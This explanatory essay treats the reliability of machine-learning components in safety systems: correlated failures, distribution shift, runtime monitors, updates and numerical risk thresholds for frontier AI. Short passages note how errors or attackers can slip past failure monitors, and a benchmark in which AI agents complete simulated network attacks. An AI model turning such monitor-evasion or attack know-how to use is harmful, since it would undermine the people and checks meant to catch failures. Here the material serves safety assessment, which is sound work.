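The probability that two programs both fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the programs will usually fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and multiplying the rates for two channels gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. The actual joint rate is 1 in 10,000, because an input that defeats one channel must be hard, so the other channel has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on it too. For the same reason, a third channel would reduce joint failures by a factor of 10 instead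 of 1,000.

To apply the model to the freight train, suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to see, and each channel misses 40% of these and none of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall, but all six miss the same obstacle with probability 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. With two occasions a day, this gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is 340 times the SIL 3 target and too high even for SIL 1. Milder variation would raise the rate much less. If each channel missed 7% of one half of the obstacles and 1% of the other half, the rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the SIL 3 target.

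Two methods can also fail together less often than multiplying their error rates predicts. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's extension of the model, in which teams use different methods and each method has its own difficulty function. The term added to the product is the covariance of the two functions, which is negative if one method does well where the other does badly. This is a good reason to pair a neural network with conventional image processing, as the freight train does. But a dark object at dusk may have too little contrast for either method, so developers have to measure whether the two tend to miss different obstacles.

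### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Some engineers already relied on separately written programs in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently.

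Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

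Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Many came from subtle points of geometry. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed on every input where the second did.

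Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with fairly short programs. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than multiplication predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses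 them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program accounted for much of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed less than once in a million tests on average.

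### Neural networks trained separately

Gottschalk and colleagues directly measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters. It was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing a network's structure or starting weights made almost no difference. On small colour photographs, the correlation was still 0.65 when the training images, structure and starting weights all differed.

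If two channels each miss with probability p, the probability that both miss is

ρp(1 − p) + p²

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 4% | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The more reliable the channels are, the more a small correlation matters. If each misses 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the channels were independent. In the example with hard obstacles, which made the freight train 340 times too dangerous, the correlation is about 0.38. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations well above that between networks given the same image.

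They also tried training networks to avoid each other's errors. This brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

These results come from simple networks with high error rates, so the correlations may not carry over to a modern obstacle detector. Some handwritten letters are also ambiguous to any reader, which would make networks fail on them together. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that the examples every model got wrong did not seem harder for people to classify, so an assessor may be unable to pick out such inputs by looking at them.

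### Language models that give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

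Agreement on wrong answers matters for a voter that compares answers, but it does not show how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by measuring, among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The distinction disappears for an obstacle detector, because two channels that both miss an obstacle give the same wrong answer, "clear track".

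*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a vote. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so even a design that needed only one correct answer, as the freight train needs only one channel to see the obstacle, would have failed on 1.6%. The best model alone failed on 9.5%, so adding the 14 others would have reduced failures only about sixfold.

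Models may also be confident in the errors they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave consistent answers to the questions they both got wrong, so a monitor that checked for uncertainty would probably have missed these errors. The comparison covered only 46 questions.

A single model's errors also cluster, much like misses in successive images. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, applies several checks to each task. For 12 of 15 models, tasks with either no failed checks or at least four were more common than independent errors would predict. On easy and medium tasks, the errors of leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still clustered after an adjustment for difficulty.

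### Channels with different sensors

Channels that use different sensors are more likely to fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. At a miss rate of 4%, two channels with that correlation would still miss together seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

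*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for one channel with cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If mud covers the camera lens or a metal plate on the road disrupts the radar, the other channel can take over. The argument is strong when a fault disables one kind of sensor, but weaker when a pedestrian appears in heavy rain, which can obscure both camera images and lidar returns.

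*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts independence as a reasonable assumption for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It warns that the assumption can fail when software delays or corrupts sensor data before the system combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. The symptoms may then look like an ordinary cluttered scene, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

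### The freight train's case for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues treat the two channels in each module as independent because they have separate hardware and the train stops if bad weather makes the images useless. The channels might still evaluate images in a similar way, and the researchers propose to test for this statistically.

In the proposed test, developers would run both channels on the same images and identify the pixels essential to each channel's decision. They would then apply a χ² test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, to the two sets of pixels. If the test found a relationship, they would retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues would treat the misses as independent and multiply the miss rates.

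The first reason is convincing for hardware failures. The second covers images so bad that the camera can detect the problem, but not a dusk scene in which the track is visible and a dark obstacle is not. The pixel test doesn't measure joint misses. One channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, yet both could miss it in poor light. A χ² test may also find no relationship because it used too few images. The three modules differ in their training and software, but their cameras all record the same obstacle in the same light.

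### Counting joint misses

A direct test would show all six channels the same obstacles and count how many they miss together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies Eckhardt and Lee's model to AI systems that write and check software, proposes a suitable measure called the "coincident-failure ratio". This is the observed rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. The same calculation gives about 10 for Knight and Leveson's experiment and 3.7 for the repeat with AI agents.

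A test with only 1,000 obstacles could expose strong dependence between two channels. A channel with a 4% miss rate would miss about 40 of them, and an independent second channel should also miss one or two of those. In the example with hard obstacles, the second channel would miss 16 of the 40, and at a correlation of 0.6 it would miss about 25.

Confirming the freight train's final figure would be much harder. With two occasions a day, the SIL 3 target allows all six channels to miss together on about 1 occasion in 830,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 2.5 million separate obstacles without a joint miss. The same result with 30,000 obstacles would support a rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving two channels have a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Butler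 and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

Engineers can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the second channel fails on the obstacles that the first one misses. The lidar brake described earlier had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on those obstacles, so that calculation did not assume independence. To demonstrate the rate at 95% confidence, developers would need 3,000 obstacles that the model has missed and the brake has caught. If the model misses 1% of obstacles, they would have to search about 300,000 recorded obstacles to find that many.

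## What happens to a failure rate when conditions change

A miss rate measured on 300,000 recorded obstacles applies to the places, seasons and hours in which they were recorded. If a model misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% by night, its overall miss rate rises from 0.29% to 0.67% when the share of pedestrians it meets at night rises from 10% to 30%. The same model would then exceed a 0.5% limit it previously met.

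An error rate therefore applies to a particular model under a particular operational profile. Pai's sum, Σ P(x) · e(x), can change in three ways. More night driving changes P(x) for inputs that testers have already sampled. New kinds of input, such as the first electric scooters, raise P(x) above zero for inputs that were missing from the test. The right answer to an unchanged input can also change. Suppose a railway trained its detector to ignore workers in orange vests beside the track, and a new rule requires trains to stop for them. Then e(x) goes from 0 to 1 for every image of such a worker. Developers who know about the rule can relabel their old test images and recalculate the rate, but a monitor that checks only the images would not detect the change, because they look the same as before.

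### Reweighting the old test results

If the mix of inputs has changed but the miss rate within each group has not, testers can reuse their results. They multiply each group's miss rate by the group's new share and add up the products, as in the calculation that gave 0.67%. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It requires no new images, but testers must know the new shares.

The miss rate within a group can easily change. If the night images in the test came from lit city streets and the fleet moves to unlit country roads, the model might miss 6% of pedestrians at night instead of 2%. The overall rate would then be 1.87%, almost three times the reweighted figure.

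Goldman and Tsotsos add that reweighting requires every image to have had some chance of entering the test set, and images that nobody put on the internet had none. Reweighting also requires a census or a good random sample of the new conditions, and they consider the lack of one the biggest obstacle for computer vision. The obstacle is smaller than they suggest for broad groups such as night driving, because an operator can calculate its share from vehicle logs. But the logs don't show which kinds of night scene the test left out.

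Testers can divide the images into narrower groups. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the operational design domain (ODD) by conditions such as weather and lighting and keeps a separate failure estimate, with its uncertainty, for each combination. Images within a narrow group are more alike, but each group has fewer tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what happens when a thinly tested group becomes common. If a system passes nᵢ tests of each type of demand i without a failure, and that type makes up a share pᵢ of demands in use, the upper bound on the failure probability at confidence C is about

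largest value of (pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1 / (1 − C))

When each type of demand is as common in use as in the test, the formula reduces to the ordinary zero-failure rule. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate, but only 6 of the tests involve the rarest of five types of demand. If that type rises from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound becomes 40 times as high, because six passes can't rule out a 39% failure rate on that type. The formula gives 51 times because it is a cautious approximation.

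Extra tests of the rare types are a fairly cheap remedy:

| Tests | Total | 95% bound if any one type becomes 10 percentage points more common |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 3,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| 300 more of the rarest type | 3,300 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 more of every type | 4,500 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

A developer who knew nothing about the future mix of the five types would need 3,000 tests of each, or 15,000 in all, to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for any mix.

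Testers can also deliberately make the test harder than ordinary use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe a test that contains more of the demand types on which the system is most likely to fail. The failure rate in use should then be no higher than in the test, unless the testers were wrong about which types are hard.

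### Inputs outside the tested conditions

Reweighting can't help with inputs unlike anything in the test. The formula from Kläs and colleagues counts all of these as failures, because nobody can take a representative sample of them. Without a monitor, it becomes

p ≤ p_in (1 − p_out) + p_out

where p is the overall failure probability, p_in is the failure probability within the tested conditions and p_out is the probability that an input lies outside them. In the stop sign example, a p_out of 0.0005 lowers the limit for p_in from 0.002 to about 0.0015, so the component may miss about 105 signs in a test of 100,000 images instead of 148. If one label in 1,000 is also wrong, the limit on the measured miss rate falls to 0.0005, a quarter of the original target.

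Kläs and colleagues expect p_out to grow over time, as new types of buildings and road users appear and authorities redesign signs. If it grew by 0.0005 a year, out-of-scope inputs alone would use up the whole 0.002 after four years. Even a component that made no mistakes in testing would then miss the target.

At a target of 10⁻⁵, the strictest figure in the SIL 4 band for rarely used functions, fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands can be out of scope, even if the model is perfect within the tested conditions. Kläs and colleagues estimate this rate, p_out, from fleet records and expert opinion, because statistics alone are usually not enough. Testers could try to check the estimate by sampling, but 95% confidence would take 300,000 random demands with none out of scope, and the sample would miss anything that first appears later. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would therefore depend on expert judgement about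 rare events, however many images the developers test.

The bound may be far too pessimistic, since models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. If a model failed on only one in ten out-of-scope demands, those demands could be ten times as common with the same overall failure rate. But nobody has the representative sample of out-of-scope demands needed to show that a model fails that rarely.

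Developers can misjudge even their own data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using a public dataset made for this task. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside an ODD that limits the aircraft's position and angles. They could check this because the dataset included the aircraft's position for each image, but it did not record weather or lighting.

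### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector that compares new images with the training data could warn the system when it leaves the tested conditions. Henriksson and colleagues tried three such detectors on four networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. When set to catch 95% of the images from a different photo collection, the detectors also rejected 46–72% of the familiar images. The results depended heavily on the network. With images of random noise, the best detector for one network rejected 0.5% of familiar images, while the best for another rejected 98%.

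Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error. Dario and colleagues explain that a model may get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. They therefore recommend also checking the model's internal signals and outputs for signs that it is making a mistake.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a network that detects people. The monitor compares the network's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects images in which it predicts the network will miss someone. They trained it on images in which the network had found everyone and images in which it had missed someone. They set its false alarm rate to 5% on familiar photographs, then counted the people the network missed in the images the monitor accepted.

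| Images | Missed without the monitor | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 35.7% | 15.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| Average of six new kinds of image | 70.9% | 65.8% |

The monitor more than halves the misses in familiar photographs but prevents only about a sixth of misses in bad weather, when a car would need it most. The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results show 34% for the new kinds. The six new kinds include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, so their average has little bearing on roads.

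Zimmermann and colleagues also tested three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, the detectors scored 52 to 54 at predicting misses in familiar photographs, compared with 93 for the new monitor. A system that relied on the detectors would have had almost no warning of these misses.

Like Kläs and colleagues, Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that developers can establish how accurate such detectors are. They add that a car on a motorway can't switch off its perception while the images are unfamiliar.

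### Measuring errors in use

Developers could instead measure the miss rate in use and compare it with the test result. This requires the correct answers for recent inputs, which in many fields arrive late or incomplete, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The model's log can supply some of these answers without extra work, since the model may easily detect at 20 metres a pedestrian it missed at 60, but the log has no record of pedestrians the model never detects.

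Many operators monitor a model's inputs for changes. SafeML, described in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data, and uses it to estimate how much accuracy the model has lost. Users must decide how large a distance to accept. But *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* reports that measures of input change correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) adds that such monitors raise false alarms when the change is harmless. It proposes a method that detects deterioration without needing the correct answers, but guarantees this only under certain assumptions about how the inputs have changed.

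*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that tracks a model's error over time and raises an alarm when the error rises too far above its normal level, while limiting the probability of a false alarm. Any such alarm will be slow when failures are rare. Suppose a model's miss rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Over 5,000 demands, the operator should expect 10 misses instead of 5. An alarm set at 10 misses would go off about 3% of the time if the miss rate had not changed, and it would catch the doubling only 54% of the time.

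If emergency braking is needed once every 100 hours, 5,000 demands take 500,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would drive that many hours in two months. The tank, with one demand a year, would take 5,000 years to reach 5,000 demands.

### Evidence after an update

Developers often retrain a model when they find a problem, and nobody has measured the new version's failure rate. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

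Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true could be as low as 0.89. In the worst case, the new version fails on every demand if either belief is false, and its expected failure probability is

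0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.11

Before any tests of the new version, the old record therefore supports an expected failure rate no better than about 1 in 9. This rate falls quickly as tests succeed, because the first success rules out a version that always fails. The table compares the result with that of an assessor who ignores the old version and starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely.

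| Successful tests of the new version | Expected failure probability using the old record | Ignoring the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The old version's record helps most in the first few hundred tests. By 1,000 tests it makes no difference, and further tests never bring the cautious estimate of the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor's two beliefs are consistent with both versions failing at exactly that rate. Littlewood and colleagues can get a lower estimate by giving some probability to the old version having no faults. That assumption may be reasonable for a simple protection system, but no developer could defend it for a pedestrian detector.

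Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who has a full probability distribution for the old version's failure rate would be too optimistic to start from the same distribution for the new version, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. If the old version was bad, the new one may be only somewhat better, and it could then pass many tests that a thoroughly bad version would fail. In one of their examples, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 successful tests, while the cautious calculation gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

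The assessor still has to justify being 90% sure that the new version is no worse. This is easiest when an update only adds an independent monitor that can stop the machine, one of the cases Salako and colleagues consider. The new version should then fail only on demands where the old one also failed, whereas a retrained model may fail on demands the old one handled correctly.

Developers of trained models can run the old and new versions on the same recorded demands and count the obstacles that only the new version misses, whereas a valve manufacturer can't replay last year's demands to a new valve. The recordings must not have been used in retraining, which usually excludes the failures that prompted the update. They also contain only what the cameras saw while the old version was driving.

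The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that engineers believe is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane rocket as a case where that belief was wrong.

### Attackers who choose the inputs

An operational profile describes inputs that arrive regardless of the model's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. If a model gets one image in a million wrong and an attacker finds that image, they can show it every time, so the failure probability during the attack is 1. The overall failure probability then has the same form as the out-of-scope bound, with the share of demands under attack in place of p_out. This share is not stable, because a trick that fools one car will probably fool every car with the same model, and a video can spread the trick overnight.

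Detectors of unfamiliar inputs offer limited protection. Dario and colleagues class adversarial images, which an attacker alters in ways that people can't see, as a source of errors on familiar data. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attacker who fools both the person detector and the general-purpose vision model could also evade their monitor. Formal verification can prove that small changes to a particular image won't alter the model's output, but Goldman and Tsotsos note that current methods may not work for every image a system could receive.

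Hardware failure budgets leave out sabotage too. Engineers rely on locks and inspections to stop people from cutting brake hoses, and don't estimate a failure rate for it. They could also treat attacks on a model as a security problem outside the failure budget. But these attacks can require less access than cutting a hose, which involves reaching the vehicle. Someone only needs access to a platform to place the sticker that stops the driverless train.

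### Whether hardware has the same problem

Engineers who want to give trained models a share of the failure budget can reply that hardware failure rates also hold only in stated environments. Engineers still use a valve's failure rate even though it may not apply in salt spray or above the rated pressure. Littlewood and Strigini would regard a test that omits night-time conditions as a sampling mistake rather than a reason to reject failure rates.

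A failure rate can be valid under some conditions and not others. For a valve, a few measurable quantities, such as temperature, pressure and vibration, describe most of the environment. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that hardware engineers test products under stated loads and, if they understand why a product fails, can speed up the test by increasing the load. Suppose a seal wears out twice as fast for every 10 °C of extra heat. One month at 80 °C then causes as much wear as 16 months at 40 °C, and the engineers can calculate the seal's life at temperatures they never tested. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a machine learning detector's miss rate changes from one city to another.

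Hardware also tends to fail gradually across a fleet. If a batch of valves corrodes faster than expected, some stick before others, so the operator can replace the rest. But if a country introduces a stop sign that a model can't recognise, every car with that model may start missing it on the same day.

The comparison with hardware works best where engineers control the surroundings. A camera above a factory machine can have a fixed view and constant artificial light, and a light sensor can stop the machine if the brightness leaves the tested range. A car can also measure brightness and rainfall, but it has no sensor that detects whether a person crossing the road resembles anything in the test set.

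## Numerical risk thresholds for general-purpose AI

A factory can keep the view and lighting of a camera above a machine constant. The developer of a general-purpose model, which can write software, answer medical questions and do many other tasks, has far less control over how people use it. Governments have still asked developers to decide how much risk is too much. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which someone has to act. The thresholds in the SIL table are failure rates, but the developers of the most capable models mostly set thresholds for what a model can do.

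### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. If tests show that a model has the ability, the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with the limits in older industries, which are based on both how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable.

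A dangerous capability makes a certain harm possible, but the probability of that harm also depends on outside factors, such as the number of attackers and their motives. Ziosi and colleagues think capability thresholds often neglect these factors. The thresholds resemble the part of a SIL that prescribes development methods, since a higher level calls for stricter measures in both cases. But a SIL also sets a maximum failure rate based on a tolerable frequency of accidents, and capability thresholds are usually not based on such a frequency.

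*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. It scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, for Anthropic, was 34%. All 12 scored 0% on the criterion that a developer state the most risk it will accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, with numbers for both.

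Some developers set numerical thresholds for the severity of a harm but not for its probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both definitions apply equally to a harm with a yearly probability of one in ten and a harm with a yearly probability of one in a million.

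The review covers published commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the 12 policies. They scored an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### A proposal based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every developer and gives an example of why developers' current thresholds are hard to compare. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's "High" level for cyber risk, which led to extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack that month, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the policy required no response to the result.

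For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues convert each scenario into expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all scenarios. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins of one kind a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm becomes $30 million, so the model adds $20 million.

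Another factor adjusts for access. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, less than 1 if only vetted customers can use it, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

The probability of success for skilled criminals comes from a benchmark in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. The table includes a confidence interval for some results.

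| Model | Released | Full attacks completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Anterola and colleagues put the success rates of the first two models below 5%. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule, showing that with 95% confidence would take 59 failed attempts in a row. The benchmark also differs from real crime. For instance, every attack starts from the same point of entry, which a real criminal would have to find.

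Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, one of the thresholds that California's law on advanced AI uses to define a catastrophe. A developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to stay below that threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident, while the $68 billion is an annual total that consists mostly of small crimes such as phishing.

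The cost of cybercrime could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they left out the use of AI for defence. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from low-skilled criminals, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion is fairly robust to uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime and the effect of AI on defence, but not to every error in the other inputs. Whether vetting customers would be enough depends on how well the vetting works, and they had no measurements of that.

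The final proposed threshold for cyberattacks doesn't use the dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest level if its rate of completing the full attack is distinguishable from zero, in a number of trials fixed beforehand and with a fixed computing budget. The lower confidence bound on the rate must be above zero, a requirement meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But the chosen bound, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever at least one trial succeeds, so one lucky run would still be enough.

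The method started from expected harm but produced another capability threshold, though an outside tester can check this one. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. For models that automate AI research, they based the threshold on how fast AI is improving instead of on expected harm.

### Arguments for and against numbers

Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer that states no acceptable probability of harm still accepts one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to examine. Similarly, leaving software out of a fault tree amounts to assigning it a failure rate of zero. When the calculation is explicit, like the one for cyberattacks, anyone who thinks an input is wrong can change it and see how the result changes.

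Numbers also make it easier to notice when a developer relaxes a threshold. The second version of Google DeepMind's policy had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". An auditor could have used data to check for a doubling, but would have to argue about what counts as substantial acceleration.

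Several developers allow themselves to judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow undetected. Unlike a fixed limit, a rule that lets each new model be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available would allow the risk to more than double in eight releases.

The usual objection to numerical thresholds is false precision, because a single figure can hide how uncertain its inputs are. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify. Others, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no accident record from which to estimate a rate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore lets developers describe a risk in words, such as "moderate". This avoids false precision, but two developers could use the same word for risks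 that differ a hundredfold.

The code also asks developers to use state-of-the-art methods to model risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are.

Developers may also set thresholds for whatever they can measure. In biology, most tests of AI models cover knowledge, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later, practical stages of making a weapon, where the consequences could be greatest, so they declined to set a number. A developer under pressure to publish a number could base it on the knowledge tests instead, and it would look as precise as one based on tests of the practical stages.

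In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) focus more on who sets the threshold. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which is close to today's death rate on US roads. He believed technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept.

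Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now use the prospect of an arms race with China to justify weaker risk limits, although American engineers developed the nuclear limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the limits that already apply in those fields.

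This is an argument against letting developers choose their own limits, and it does not rule out limits set by a legislature or regulator. It does raise a problem with measuring risk by expected harm. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr associated autocratic societies with treating the social cost of an accident as proportional to its expected harm. The certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives have the same expected harm, but the public may want a much stricter limit on the second.

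### Demands that nobody can list

Comparing a model with any of these limits requires an estimate of how often it will cause harm. The failure-budget method starts this estimate with a demand. The tank's shutdown function faces one kind of demand, high pressure, and has one correct response. A general-purpose model receives countless kinds of request, many of which have no single correct answer.

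Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants. The method depends on engineers being able to identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers.

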